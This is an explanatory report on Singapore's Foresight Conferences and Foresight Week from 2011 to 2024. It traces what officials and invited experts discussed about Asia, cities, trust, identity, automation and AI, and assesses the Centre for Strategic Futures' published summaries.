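# Singapore's Foresight Conference and Foresight Week: what they have said about AI and emerging technology

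## What the Foresight Conference and Foresight Week are

The Foresight Conference is a two-day meeting in Singapore where government officials and invited outsiders discuss how the world may change over the next ten or twenty years. The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), a think tank inside the Prime Minister's Office, held the first in October 2011 and the sixth in 2024. The first five were part of Singapore Foresight Week, in which other bodies ran a security symposium and, in most years, a workshop on complexity.

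None of the six editions had artificial intelligence as its theme. Participants discussed Asia, public policy, cities or identity, and raised technology when it was relevant to those subjects. The 2019 edition came closest, with the theme Society 4.0, CSF's shorthand for society as shaped by the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularised that label for technologies that join physical, digital and biological systems.

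### The think tank behind it

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) uses "foresight" to mean organised thinking about several possible futures in order to make better decisions now, rather than to predict a single outcome. Singapore's government took it up in the late 1980s in the Ministry of Defence, where large equipment purchases forced planners to look 10 to 15 years ahead. They used scenario planning, which involves writing several contrasting accounts of the future and testing plans against each. According to CSF's *Who We Are* page, the government set up a Scenario Planning Office in 1995, renamed it the Strategic Policy Office in 2003, and created CSF inside it in 2009 to study blind spots, do long-range research and try out new methods. On 1 July 2015, CSF moved into the new Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates planning across ministries.

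In the tenth-anniversary issue of the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight*, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, gave the usual reason for this work, that a small, open and globalised country has to plan ahead. The SARS epidemic of 2003 and the financial crisis of 2008 both reached Singapore from abroad. Officials in other governments give similar reasons. *Building Foresight Capability* (Washington, 2022) reports a discussion among Australian federal and state officials who were building foresight teams because Covid-19 had exposed how poorly their governments anticipated shocks. It describes Singapore as being considered a world leader in foresight.

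The second volume of *Conversations for the Future*, the Centre for Strategic Futures' (CSF) history of its own work, says a foresight unit must be "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of its organisation, borrowing a line about the scenario team at the oil company Shell. CSF's 2015 move into the Strategy Group brought its staff closer to policymakers' preoccupations, from which they wanted some distance. CSF still counts the move as a gain, because staff see more of what worries policymakers and can challenge their assumptions more effectively.

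The conference is only one way the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) collects outside views. CSF reports on its *Networks* page that it meets more than 200 "thought leaders" each year through visits, trips, interviews and paid consultancies. It also convenes deputy secretaries every quarter to discuss emerging trends. In 2018 it co-hosted a separate workshop on risk and AI with two research centres at the University of Cambridge. Limited discussion of AI at a Foresight Conference is therefore weak evidence that the government was paying little attention to it.

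### The six editions

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) runs the Foresight Conference by invitation only. On its *Foresight Conference* page, CSF says it typically holds the event every two years and describes the participants as an eclectic mix of people from Singapore and abroad, from inside and outside government.

| Year | Dates | Theme | Number in series | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
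| 2011 | 20–21 October | The Future of Asia and Its Place in the World | First | Proceedings with programme and participant list |
| 2013 | 18–19 July | Foresight and Public Policy | Second | Report with participant list |
| 2015 | 9–10 July | Global Cities in 2035: Flows, Spaces and Flux | Third | Report with programme and participant list |
| 2017 | 20–21 July | Identities and Aspirations | Fourth | Report |
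| 2019 | 25–26 July | Society 4.0 | Fifth | Report with concept note, programme and participant list |
| 2024 | Two days | A Season for Brave Ideas: Another ___ Is Possible | None given | Glossary by participants; case study in CSF's handbook |

CSF lists no conference between 2019 and 2024. The only hint of a reason is in its handbook for foresight practitioners, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, which describes the 2024 conference as the first fully in-person gathering after the pandemic. That wording allows for an online or partly online conference in between, but CSF mentions none. On a two-year schedule, the next conference was due in 2026, but in August 2026 CSF's website still listed the 2024 conference as the latest.

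Most participants at the first conference were foreign experts, but by the third, Singapore officials made up nearly half. CSF's list for 2011 has 29 names, five of them Singapore officials, counting CSF's own senior advisor. The 2013 list has 13 officials among 32 names, and the 2015 list has 14 among 31. The other participants in those years included political scientists, economists, business executives, a historian and, in 2011, the novelist Neal Stephenson.

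The working method changed too. In 2011, according to the proceedings in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *The Future of Asia and Its Place in the World* (2012), a few people whom CSF called "Conversation Sparks" made brief remarks on each topic before a moderated discussion. Groups of six to eight then wrote stories about Asia in 2020 and presented them to everyone. The 2013 and 2015 conferences kept roughly the same format, with plenary sessions on the first day and group work on the second.

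By 2024 CSF had made the event much less structured. That year's event, a case study in CSF's handbook, brought together about 50 people behind closed doors and ran more like a long workshop than a conference. After keynote speakers opened the discussion, participants proposed their own topics, facilitators grouped these into themes, and people moved freely between groups, a format known as an unconference. Helpers called "sherpas" took notes and handled logistics, but were told not to steer the discussion. CSF reasons that complex problems do not fit a set agenda, and that heavy facilitation leaves less room for what participants want to talk about.

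The handbook presents the case study as an example of a project that puts process ahead of product. CSF claims results of that kind, namely new relationships, a willingness to experiment with formats, and the glossary. It names no policy or decision that followed. CSF was writing about its own event and had every reason to mention one, so it probably did not look for any.

### Foresight Week

The oldest part of the week is the International Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning Symposium (IRAHSS), which Singapore's National Security Coordination Secretariat runs. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. The secretariat began a horizon scanning programme in 2004 and built a software platform called RAHS to support it.

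Dave Snowden, a complexity consultant who worked on that platform, described an early symposium in a post for Cognitive Edge, the firm he founded. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) had gathered experts to review the software, parts of which came from Cognitive Edge and parts from the Arlington Institute, an American futures organisation. Snowden also closed the third symposium, in 2010. He wrote for The Cynefin Company, the firm's later name, that the event reflected how mature the foresight community's tools had become. The technology discussed in these accounts is the scanning software.

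CSF held its new Foresight Conference on 20 and 21 October 2011, directly after the fourth IRAHSS, which ran from 17 to 19 October. On the same two days as the conference, NTU and the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for the study of complex systems, held a workshop on complexity methods. Complexity science appeals to people who distrust forecasts because it studies systems whose many parts interact so closely that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts.

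Later weeks kept the pattern, with some variation in how far the groups mixed:

- In 2013 many conference participants also attended the fifth IRAHSS and a separate workshop on the next version of the RAHS system. NTU's workshop on complexity and governance ran alongside the conference, and the two groups met for a closing roundtable. Snowden noted that the organisers had originally planned more joint sessions.
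- In 2015 the sixth IRAHSS came first. Para Limes, an institute at NTU, then ran a workshop in the same convention centre as the conference. Para Limes' *Workshop* page gives its aim as a "complexity lens" through which leaders could see the world they operate in. For the first time, speakers from the workshop joined the conference for an afternoon of small-group discussion.
- In 2017 the seventh IRAHSS again preceded the conference, and NTU's Complexity Institute ran the parallel workshop, as the Centre for Strategic Futures recorded in its report on that year.
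- In 2019 CSF again held the conference in Foresight Week together with IRAHSS, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Society 4.0* report.

That is the last Foresight Week in CSF's accounts. CSF tied the 2024 conference to its own 15th anniversary instead, and its description of the conference mentions neither IRAHSS nor a complexity workshop. CSF's conference reports also don't cover the IRAHSS sessions, so they leave out anything speakers there said about AI.

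### What the Chatham House rule does to the record

Under the Chatham House rule, people may report what they heard at a meeting but not who said it or whom the speaker represented. CSF applied the rule in 2013, 2015 and 2024. The 2011 proceedings do not mention it but follow the same practice, crediting views to "participants" or "one participant". CSF's staff write the summaries, and in those for 2011 and 2013 they add that the views are not necessarily those of CSF or the government. The views in these reports are therefore not official policy and cannot be attributed to particular people. Even with the participant list, readers often cannot tell whether one person or most of the room held a view.

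The argument for the rule is that it encourages candour, and the Centre for Strategic Futures' 2013 report, *Foresight and Public Policy*, gives this some support. The report includes a remark that the debate over ministers' salaries had fed a perception that politicians were self-interested, and another that Our Singapore Conversation, a national dialogue then under way, could be seen as an attempt to create "false consciousness" among citizens. The head of the civil service was on the participant list. Such remarks would have been harder to make, and much harder for a government office to publish, with names attached.

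The drawback is that almost nobody outside can check the summary. CSF picks the guests, writes up what they said and decides later what was important about it. Washington's paper comes closest to an outside assessment, but she took her account of Singapore from Jeanette Kwek, then head of CSF, and did not evaluate the conference.

Snowden's blog offers a partial check on CSF's report for one year. He attended in 2013 and published notes on the first day in Cognitive Edge's *The future state*, naming the main speakers but cutting other material to comply with the rule. For one discussion, he wrote only that he had to remove everything. Comparing his notes with CSF's report shows some effects of anonymity and editing. CSF reported, without naming a speaker, that algorithms are displacing knowledge workers. Snowden attributes the point to Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India,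 who also cited IBM's profits from replacing people with software.

The official report compares less well with Snowden's account on a second point, because it gives only one side of an exchange. Snowden writes that the political theorist John Keane described "monitory democracy", the growth since 1945 of bodies that scrutinise those in power. The writer Pankaj Mishra replied that the phrase misses the depth of anger at technocratic elites, and said he preferred "activist" or "participatory" democracy. CSF's report includes the anger and both of Mishra's terms but omits the claim he was answering, and Keane's name is missing from the participant list.

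The gap matters most for technology. In Cognitive Edge's *The state of the future*, Snowden wrote that technology was "the dominant theme" of the second day, with talk of algorithms replacing people, robots and quantum computing. CSF's report covers that day's technology discussion in two short entries under the heading of power, one on surveillance and data and the other on quantum computing. Snowden admitted that he took no detailed notes that day because he was preparing for the final session, so his impression deserves only moderate weight. He also had a stake in the subject, having helped to build the government's scanning system. Still, his account is the only available check on CSF's summaries, and it suggests that they may understate how much people talked about technology.

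The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) has made exceptions to the rule. In its 2015 report, *Global Cities in 2035*, it named that year's keynote speaker, the sustainability scholar Sander van der Leeuw. It later credited the resilience consultant Vinay Gupta with introducing it to the "black elephant", a problem that everyone can see and no one wants to deal with, at the same conference.

### The people who return

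Peter Ho retired as head of the civil service in 2010, after more than 34 years in government, and became CSF's senior advisor. He opened both the conference and the complexity workshop in 2013 and chaired the closing roundtable in 2015. Peter Schwartz, a scenario planner and former chairman of the consultancy Global Business Network, attended in 2011, 2013 and 2015. He joined the software company Salesforce between the 2011 and 2013 events, and is now its chief futures officer and one of CSF's four Distinguished Fellows. The science-fiction writer Ken Liu is also a Distinguished Fellow, and the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight Conference 2019* page lists him as a participant that year.

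Catherine Fieschi, who directed the London think tank Counterpoint and studies populism, attended the Foresight Conference in 2013 and 2015 and, according to the *Foresight Conference 2017* page of the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), again in 2017. Aaron Maniam took part in 2013 as an official at the Civil Service College and in 2015 as a director in the trade ministry. He now teaches at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and is a CSF Fellow. Richard O'Neill, founder of the Highlands Group, was chief facilitator in 2011, returned for the next two conferences and helped CSF choose the participants for 2017.

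Eight of the 32 people on the 2013 list had also been on the 2011 list, and 14 of the 31 on the 2015 list had been there in 2013. Familiar guests make conversation easier, and some of these people have followed Singapore's affairs for years. But by Snowden's account, Schwartz himself asked at the start of the 2013 conference whether forecasters were simply reinforcing one another, and said that whenever he had got the future wrong, the cause was too little diversity of opinion. He had compared several well-known sets of global scenarios, including Shell's, and found them much alike.

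## From Asia's future to global cities: the conferences of 2011, 2013 and 2015

### 2011: Asia, with technology at the edges

The first Foresight Conference, in October 2011, was about how officials and experts look at Asia. The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) later wrote that it had prompted a fresh look at the "frames and lenses" through which people see the continent. Peter Ong, then head of the civil service, gave the opening address. The guests included Ian Bremmer, president of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group; Ian Goldin, who directed a school at Oxford for research on the future; and Didier Sornette, who studies financial crises at ETH Zurich. They mostly discussed weak global institutions, China's politics, and the links between water, food and energy.

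Participants at the 2011 conference said little about technology, but they did say that people who study global affairs neglect it. They said that social media had played a large part in that year's Arab Spring, and that the usual focus on information technology left out biotechnology and nanotechnology. In the session on resources, someone remarked how easily a person could build a guided weapon from parts sold in an electronics shop. Participants thought that such cheap weapons, or better ways to store energy, could help small players challenge richer ones.

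Artificial intelligence comes up once, in the answers to CSF's request for surprises that might arrive within ten years. Most of the answers were political, such as a stronger European Union or an awakening in North Korea. One entry grouped AI with synthetic biology, fusion energy and the exploration of the stars, with no description of what AI might do. Participants, meeting seven months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, were more specific about a "Fukushima moment" for the internet, a catastrophic failure of networks that everyone relies on.

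Groups wrote six stories imagining Asia in 2020, mainly about rivalry between states, scarce resources and natural disasters. Technology appears as cyber attacks on online financial markets, thorium reactors built in India, and social media that makes the economy more transparent. In one story, the world settles into slow growth after a series of shocks that includes global pandemics. That was a good guess for 2020, but the six stories contain so many disasters that one was likely to come close to what happened.

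### 2013: Doubts about foresight, and the robots

The second conference opened with criticism of foresight itself. Without naming the speaker, the Centre for Strategic Futures recorded a complaint that Snowden also noted: well-known sets of scenarios are much alike. Many came in pairs, with an "official pessimists' future" and an "official optimists' future". Even the US National Intelligence Council's "black swans" (rare, hard-to-predict events with large effects) sounded familiar.

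Scenarios were said to resemble one another because people who think about the future tend to seek out others who do the same, and so hear too few differing opinions. CSF thought its own event had "a certain level of diversity" and that the moments of tension had produced some of the best insights. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Scenarios could also be alike because their writers have read the same evidence correctly, and checking old sets of scenarios against what later happened would show whether they had.

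The first full session, on growth, began with a disagreement about whether technological progress was slowing because industry had used up what nineteenth-century physics made possible, or whether biology and solid-state physics, the science behind microchips, would open new room for growth. CSF recorded the question but did not answer it.

Participants were much more certain about jobs. They said algorithms were already displacing knowledge workers and robots were moving "further and further up the value chain". Productivity could rise without bringing higher pay or more leisure, they argued, because the gains would go to whoever owned the machines. Low wages would not protect workers either, since firms in India were choosing industrial robots over local labour because getting a robot was quicker and cheaper than training people. Meanwhile, a small global elite could sell its skills anywhere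 at high rates, which would widen inequality further.

This seems to conflict with the idea that progress is slowing, and CSF's record does not reconcile the two. Both can be true, because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still replaces the worker but adds little to economic output.

Participants hoped that some of the new jobs would be in care, especially for the elderly, but saw low pay and status as the obstacle. Women and migrants have traditionally done this work, and societies have not valued it. An ageing population will therefore need carers, but their jobs may not be good ones. Participants also concluded that because nobody can predict which skills will matter, Singapore's schools should teach a broad range of them, in smaller classes and with less effort spent on standardised tests.

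The claim about knowledge workers now looks more accurate as a forecast than as a description of 2013. In *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025), an article in the Singapore civil service journal ETHOS, Liana Tang of the government's Smart Nation Strategy Office notes that large technology companies have announced layoffs and hiring pauses linked to AI. She also reports that experts expect white-collar work to be more at risk than manual labour. Her description of mass displacement in Singapore, with lawyers, brokers and management consultants taking pay cuts or losing their jobs by 2025, comes from one of three scenarios. The article supports the 2013 speaker on which jobs are exposed, but it contains no employment figures, so it cannot show how many office workers in Singapore had lost work to AI by 2025 or 2026.

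The second day's session on power included a forecast that quantum computing would be "online in 2030", but so expensive that only states and large corporations could afford it. Participants feared that its owners would search people's online activity for patterns and take surveillance to unprecedented levels. The same group observed that governments could already apply big-data tools to their citizens' behaviour, and that Barack Obama's campaign had used such tools to mobilise voters.

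### The trust formula

CSF's stated result for 2013 has little to do with technology. According to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Past Foresight Conferences* page, the conference produced a framework for understanding how far citizens trust one another and their public institutions. The conference report has something smaller, a formula that came up in a group discussion:

Trust = Competence + Integrity + Intimacy − Self-Interest

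On this view, people trust a government more when it does its job well, behaves honestly and stays close to them, and less when its leaders seem to be serving themselves. None of the terms has a unit, so the formula can help organise a conversation but cannot be used to calculate anything. Read literally, it implies that a very competent government could make up for a lack of integrity, which is surely not what its proposer meant.

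Participants who applied the formula to Singapore focused on intimacy, saying that politicians' connection with ordinary citizens had weakened over the previous decade. They also argued that scale itself destroys trust, because large bureaucracies filter information until it is useless to decision-makers. One person said social cohesion starts to fall once a population reaches five million, which Singapore had already passed. CSF's report gives no evidence for that number. It also records a rival view that trust grows out of repeated dealings between people and rests on emotion, so no list of components would capture it.

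### 2015: Does anyone still need a city?

The third conference was about what global cities would look like in 2035, and this time technology was part of the main argument. The guests included the economist Tyler Cowen, Mariana Mazzucato, who studies the state's role in innovation, and Thomas Malone, whose centre at MIT studies how information technology can change the way work is organised. The Centre for Strategic Futures attributes views by name only to Peter Ho and the keynote speaker, Sander van der Leeuw.

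Van der Leeuw argued that information processing drove the growth of cities. He said that accounts, writing, law and administration appeared at around the same time because growing settlements needed them to manage their complexity. If so, digital networks reduce the need for cities, since people can now create value from anywhere. Shortages of food, water and energy may also limit how densely people can live. He concluded that megacities cannot keep expanding and will lose some of their dominance.

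A later session applied the argument to jobs. Firms gather in cities because a large population nearby gives them economies of scale, and workers live near the firms. Participants said that once people can do more of their work online, the web will be the strongest draw for talent. They also expected workers to move from job to job instead of staying with one employer. "Employment guilds" might then provide the financial security and training that long-term employers used to provide. CSF's report does not specify who would fund or run the guilds.

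Cities would have to compete as places to live. They might experiment with their own norms and attract people who liked those norms. Someone warned that people who can choose their neighbours so freely may stop meeting anyone unlike themselves, and that a city whose residents don't trust one another copes badly in a crisis.

Participants also heard evidence against the idea that online work would empty cities. In another session, participants said that talent attracts talent, and that Chinese workers kept moving to Beijing and Shanghai despite the government's efforts to build up other centres. Technology workers were the people best placed to work from anywhere, yet they were crowding into San Francisco, one of the most expensive places they could have chosen, and had pushed out artists, bakers and doctors.

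Participants disagreed about where such places come from. One argued that public policy creates markets, citing the internet, whose early forms were developed by DARPA, an American defence research agency, before entrepreneurs became involved. Another replied that Silicon Valley was an accident. This speaker said that aerospace engineers who lost their jobs after the Vietnam War retrained, and the microchip followed. When California's governor asked the head of Intel in 1978 how he could help, he was told to provide good education and otherwise stay out of the way. The first speaker conceded there had been no top-down plan but said public bodies had been involved at every stage.

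Automation came up mainly as a problem for poorer cities. Older global cities built their industries first and their populations afterwards. In Beijing, Rio de Janeiro or Mumbai, people may arrive faster than industry can grow, and if machines reduce industry's need for workers, it is unclear where the newcomers will find jobs. This worry assumes that people will keep moving to cities in large numbers, while the argument about online work assumes that they will have less reason to. Both can be true only if they concern different people, with skilled workers free to leave and poor migrants still arriving.

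### Building scenarios for 2035

On the second day the participants built scenarios together. CSF's programme and report show the steps:

1. One participant sketched two possible futures for global cities like Singapore.
2. The group named the forces it took as predetermined. These were demography, with most urban growth coming from migration, and climate change, where only the extent and speed were in doubt.
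3. It then listed the uncertainties: the quality of governance, economic growth, regional politics, and what a city aspires to become. Under growth, participants expected new technology to reward the few people able to exploit it, and asked whether social policy would have to spread the benefits.
4. They discussed what puts a city on one path or another. Success feeds on itself, they thought, as does failure, and Detroit showed how a city empties when its industry collapses. A city also does better if it uses all the talent it has. One example was people with an unusual gift for working out how proteins fold, a task that was hard even for computers. Five years later DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system, could do much of it.
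5. Finally, they described the city of 2035 along four trajectories: growth, collapse, discipline and transformation.

The four trajectories match a set of generic futures associated with Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii. In growth, present trends continue, and in collapse, the system breaks down. In discipline, a society accepts limits to protect something it values, and in transformation, technology or a change in beliefs alters the basis of life. Fixing the four types in advance makes a group spend time on futures it would rather ignore. It also avoids the optimist-and-pessimist pairs that participants had complained about in 2013, although a template that many futurists share may also produce similar scenarios.

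CSF recorded fragments, including a gated city that keeps out the "cannots" and a city split into secure and insecure districts. It did not publish a separate story for each trajectory.

The idea of a virtual city caught on. Participants imagined that within 20 years virtual reality would let people in different places meet, trade and work in a shared online city. Their model was Estonia's e-Residency, a digital identity that lets foreigners set up and run an Estonian company online. People might choose a virtual city for its strict or loose rules, and governments would compete to serve them. Singapore might offer online courts for disputes over internet transactions. Some also hoped virtual cities would reduce inequality, since a child in a poor district could attend a top school online.

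Others asked what would hold such a place together. Politics might become a contest between original citizens and e-citizens over who gets in and who decides. One remark in the report was "Why would I care?" Another participant said that any city can buy technology, and that the ones able to govern themselves would thrive. These objections seem stronger than the proposal, because E-Residency is an administrative service that requires almost nothing of the people who use it to run a business, whereas a city has to settle conflicts among people who cannot easily leave.

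### What became of the ideas

After the 2011 conference, CSF named four subjects to look at more closely: "Governance 2.0", in which citizens help to solve public problems, partly through social networks; alternatives to economic growth as a goal; integrated risk management; and ways to influence decision-makers. Alternatives to growth came up again in the 2013 session on growth.

In 2011 participants discussed the political scientist David Ronfeldt's idea that societies organise themselves through tribes, institutions, markets and networks. When it came up again in 2013, someone added that leaders in a network can have a louder voice but must build the legitimacy to use it. An essay on the role of the state in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2014* (2014) uses Ronfeldt's idea and repeats the remark about leaders almost word for word.

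The trust formula was the idea developed furthest. In *Foresight 2015* (2015), published by the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), Leong Wei Jian and Nicholas Tan credit the formula to a conference participant and explain how CSF revised it after more research. The revised formula kept competence and integrity but replaced intimacy with "connection", meaning that citizens identify with the government's goals and values. It also dropped self-interest as a separate term and added "authenticity", the belief that the government sincerely wants to address people's concerns.

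CSF then worked with the Civil Service College on case studies for public officers, and with the college and researchers in Hawaii on a card game. In the game, a dealer draws an event, such as a power cut, and a public mood, such as anger. One team plays the government agencies and responds. The other plays the public and scores each agency and the government as a whole, with scores carrying over between rounds. In trials, players found that one bad move undid the trust built by many good ones, and that logical arguments were not always the best way to win trust. The game was still a prototype in 2015, so CSF had no evidence yet that this teaching tool changed how officers behaved.

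CSF and the Ministry of Manpower studied automation after 2013, but their study grew out of a 2012 exercise in which decision-makers had already voted automation and jobs the most concerning of more than 300 issues. The conference therefore deserves less credit for the study than the dates might suggest. The study found that more than a third of the jobs held by Singapore citizens were at risk within 5 to 20 years. That estimate uses a method by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that rates whether machines could technically do a job, not whether employers will use them. The study also drew on about 30 interviews. It expected accountants to lose routine tasks such as preparing tax returns, and found that nurses faced little risk, while drivers and others in jobs that are easy to enter faced the most. Tang reported nearly the reverse ranking ten years later.

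The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) called the ideas from 2015 "seeds" for exploratory projects, and its *Foresight 2017* (2017) describes what came of some of them. Mazzucato discussed innovation policy in July 2015 with the agencies that were setting Singapore's S$19 billion research strategy. April Rinne, an adviser on the sharing economy who had attended the conference, returned in early 2016 to run workshops for policymakers. CSF also held discussions titled "Virtual Singapore and the Human Cloud".

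In an article in the same volume, Derrick Cham narrows the idea of the virtual city to a question about labour. Cham describes the "human cloud" as a global pool of skilled remote workers, and suggests that it could help employers who cannot find staff nearby. E-Residency appears again, as an example of the services such workers need, like online tax payment and legally binding digital signatures. Cham's version is more modest than the one in the conference report and easier to defend, because it doesn't require people to feel like citizens of a virtual city.

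The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Driving Forces Cards 2035*, a workshop deck published in late 2016, covers similar themes. One card, "Human substitution", describes driverless vehicles, algorithms that replace lawyers, and AI that stands in for friends and romantic partners. The card's question is whether machines will push people higher up the value chain or replace them entirely. Another card describes people who sell their skills by the task instead of holding one job. More than 80 officials contributed to the work behind the deck and the cards cite no sources, so the overlap may come as much from what everyone was reading in 2016 as from the conferences.

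## AI enters the discussion: the conferences of 2017 and 2019

### 2017: Work, income and meaning

The fourth conference, in July 2017, was about identity. It covered how people see themselves, how others classify them, and what a government should do about either. Catherine Fieschi gave the opening keynote. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes on identity and multiculturalism, opened the second day with a commentary on the first. Several guests studied religion, including the historian Philip Jenkins, the sociologist Linda Woodhead and Ebrahim Moosa, a scholar of Islam. The guests on the technology side were Thomas Philbeck, who worked on the Fourth Industrial Revolution at the World Economic Forum; Nick Yee, who studies how people behave in video games; and Richard MacKinnon, who ran Borgfest, a "cyborg pride festival".

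The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Identities and Aspirations* (2017) mentions AI by name only once, in the most ambitious argument of the conference. Through their jobs, most adults produce something, get paid for it, and gain some purpose and standing. The argument was that production, income and meaning will have to separate as automation and AI compete with people at more tasks, because few people can earn a living from production if machines do most of it. One participant already saw signs of this among the very rich, who often live on rent, and among the most vulnerable, who may live on social security. If a few people came to guide the whole economy, it was hard to see how even middle-class incomes could stay tied to production.

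The premise CSF recorded is too weak to support this conclusion. When machines take over some tasks, workers can move to others, as they have before. Most people's income would separate from production only if machines could do nearly everything more cheaply than people.

The argument also conflates a forecast with a demand. Production can come to depend less on human labour without anyone deciding that it should. Landlords can live on what they own without producing anything, but a person who loses a wage and owns nothing needs somebody to provide another income, as benefit claimants do. CSF recorded no discussion of who would pay, although participants in 2013 had already warned that the gains would go to the owners of the machines.

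One participant thought people could at least find meaning outside work, because work became central to identity only in modern times. The participant argued that Renaissance scientists and artists did not attach great meaning to their jobs. This example is doubtful, because Renaissance painters signed their work and competed hard for commissions, and surnames such as Smith and Baker suggest that people were identified by their trades long before then. The broader point, that societies differ in how much weight they put on jobs, is more plausible and doesn't depend on this example.

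Participants suggested that a "symbolic economy", in which people earn and trade status, belonging and connections, might take over some of the role of work. They gave the present-day example of well-to-do Emiratis who care less about work than about falconry or opening an art gallery. These people are already wealthy, so the example assumes the income that automation would put in doubt. One person's gain in status is also usually another's loss, so a symbolic economy could have as many losers as the job market.

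### Cyborgs, avatars and board games

Participants in 2017 also said that people with prosthetic enhancements might feel privileged if their devices let them do more than others can. They cited Viktoria Modesta, a celebrity born with a withered leg, whose specially designed artificial leg transformed her self-confidence.

People could have several identities online. A garbage collector might also be a chieftain in World of Warcraft, a fantasy game with many players. But users brought much of their ordinary life with them. In Second Life, a virtual world where they could have invented almost anything, they wanted designer clothes and fancy hairstyles. Users of virtual reality insisted on chairs for their avatars in meetings, though avatars don't need to sit. This tendency counts against the hope, voiced in 2015, that virtual cities would reduce inequality.

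Games also provided a small example of automation weakening a community. Players of the older online game EverQuest had no maps or databases, so they had to ask one another for help. Designers of newer games automated many such functions to remove a nuisance, but unintentionally gave players less reason to talk.

One participant predicted that technology would be for the masses, while the elite would distinguish itself by skill at "analogue human interaction". The evidence was that many people in technology companies restrict their children's use of iPhones, and that board games were gaining ground. But parents who limit their children's screen time are not opting out of technology, especially if they work in the industry. A more modest prediction, that another person's attention will become a luxury, seems more likely.

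### 2019: Society 4.0 and its label

CSF held the fifth conference in July 2019, the year CSF turned ten. The guests included Geoff Mulgan, head of the British innovation foundation Nesta, and Eugene Wei, former head of video at the virtual-reality company Oculus. The programme lists Fieschi and Ken Liu, evidently as the keynote speakers for the first and second days.

The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight Conference 2019 Report* (2019) includes the concept note that set out four lenses for looking at the future society:

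- Individuals: what happens to the self when gender, genes and ability no longer fix who a person is.
- Relationships: how people will form ties as loneliness spreads, families change and technology comes between them.
- Time: how people will plan lives of more than 100 years, or several lives at once online.
- Value: what people will prize once productivity and GDP seem inadequate as measures.

In the note, CSF predicted that the Fourth Industrial Revolution would disrupt life at least as much as the first had. Not everyone at the conference accepted the term. One participant called it "dangerous framing" because it suggests that the whole world is going through the same change, when some places have not yet had the first industrial revolution. Another thought the real revolution was in communications, and that the important question was how people relate to one another across distance and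 time. A third placed the present in a long history of people "hacking" themselves, beginning with the use of writing to extend memory. This participant said that today's methods are faster, more powerful and not entirely within human control, and that corporations own many of them.

The objection to the label is sound, since numbering the revolutions does imply that everyone has reached the fourth. But the objection doesn't settle how large the change is, and a country that missed the first revolution can still feel the effects of the latest one.

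CSF summed up the two days with the metaphor of a "quantum society", in which opposite tendencies exist side by side. Individuals would be both more and less empowered. They would have more free time but feel that they had less, and they would want a shared national or religious story but also demand their own. CSF also asked whether there could be "quantum governance" to match, but didn't work out what that would be.

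As a forecast, this is almost impossible to disprove, because it would be confirmed whether people gained or lost power. It is useful only where its two halves refer to different things. For example, social media gives ordinary people larger audiences than medieval kings had, but a company decides which of them get heard.

Participants also said that virtual worlds free people from their bodies yet make them more preoccupied with bodies. The evidence for this varied in quality. Published research co-authored by Yee supports the claim that men and women in World of Warcraft play healers in equal proportion, but mostly use female characters to do it. CSF also reported a "study" that found attractiveness on the dating app Tinder to be more unequal than the economies of 95.1% of countries, but the endnote leads to a blog post written under the name "Worst-Online-Dater".

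### What participants said about AI

AI comes up in five places in the report and concept note, never for more than a few sentences:

- Participants wondered whether AI could count as an agent once it does things that only people used to do. The remark stands next to one about people who regard animals and plants as subjects.
- One participant said that anyone predicting AI's long-term effects should look at how evolution produced human intelligence, and not at recent events such as the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data.
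- In the concept note, CSF wrote that AI able to read faces and emotions "better than our loved ones can" was redefining relationships. It gave no source.
- Participants expected AI to help people write stories. It could, for instance, digest the thousands of comments that readers leave on serial web comics, so that authors could work the suggestions into later episodes.
- Human values and emotion, which CSF called "heartware", would matter more in a future that measures human value by what AI cannot automate.

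The remark about evolution is the most interesting of these, but CSF did not develop it. The reasoning seems to be that AI's largest effects will come from its being intelligent, and that humans are the only earlier case of a powerful new intelligence. Human evolution is a broader precedent than Cambridge Analytica, which involved one company and one set of data. When one species became much better at thinking than the rest, most of the others lost control over their surroundings. Evolution also shows that a process with no understanding can produce minds that understand, which makes it harder to insist that engineers never could.

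However, one case is a weak basis for prediction. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and had no purpose, while companies build AI deliberately, sell it and can change it. Laws and business models will therefore shape what AI does, and Cambridge Analytica is better evidence about those than the early hominids are. The participant made a good case about how large the change could be, but a much weaker one about how it would unfold. Another participant cited Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, which is consistent with this assessment.

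The claim about human worth is weaker. If people's value depends on what they can do that AI can't, they lose value whenever AI improves, even though they haven't changed. A newborn baby can do no useful task, yet nobody thinks it worthless. The claim makes more sense as a forecast about wages, because employers do pay more for what machines can't supply.

Even then, emotion may not give people the advantage over AI that participants hoped for. CSF's own concept note had just said that AI could read emotions better than a spouse does. One could answer that recognising sadness is different from caring about it. CSF had recorded a similar distinction at the 2018 workshop on risk and AI, where it noted that AI could recognise emotions but could not understand them as people do. It is unclear whether customers will pay for the difference, and those who only want to feel understood may not.

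### Platforms as lords, and three ways to cope

Participants had more to say about the companies behind social media than about AI. One called the platforms "fiefdoms" and their owners "feudal lords" who are not accountable to any public and can decide whose voices to amplify. Their software works as law, since an upgrade or a changed algorithm can shut out a person or a group. Users are playing "someone else's game", even though they may feel they are taking part in a democracy. Another participant described social media designers as the new urban planners, because they control how people meet.

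The comparison captures platform owners' lack of accountability but overstates their power. Users can leave a platform, though they lose contacts there, and governments can fine or block one, so the claim that platform owners were becoming more important than national authorities went too far. Some participants also doubted that new media was to blame for dividing society, since newspapers and television had already done much to divide it. One cited Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post a belief and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum stays civil, but only with a lot of structure and regulation.

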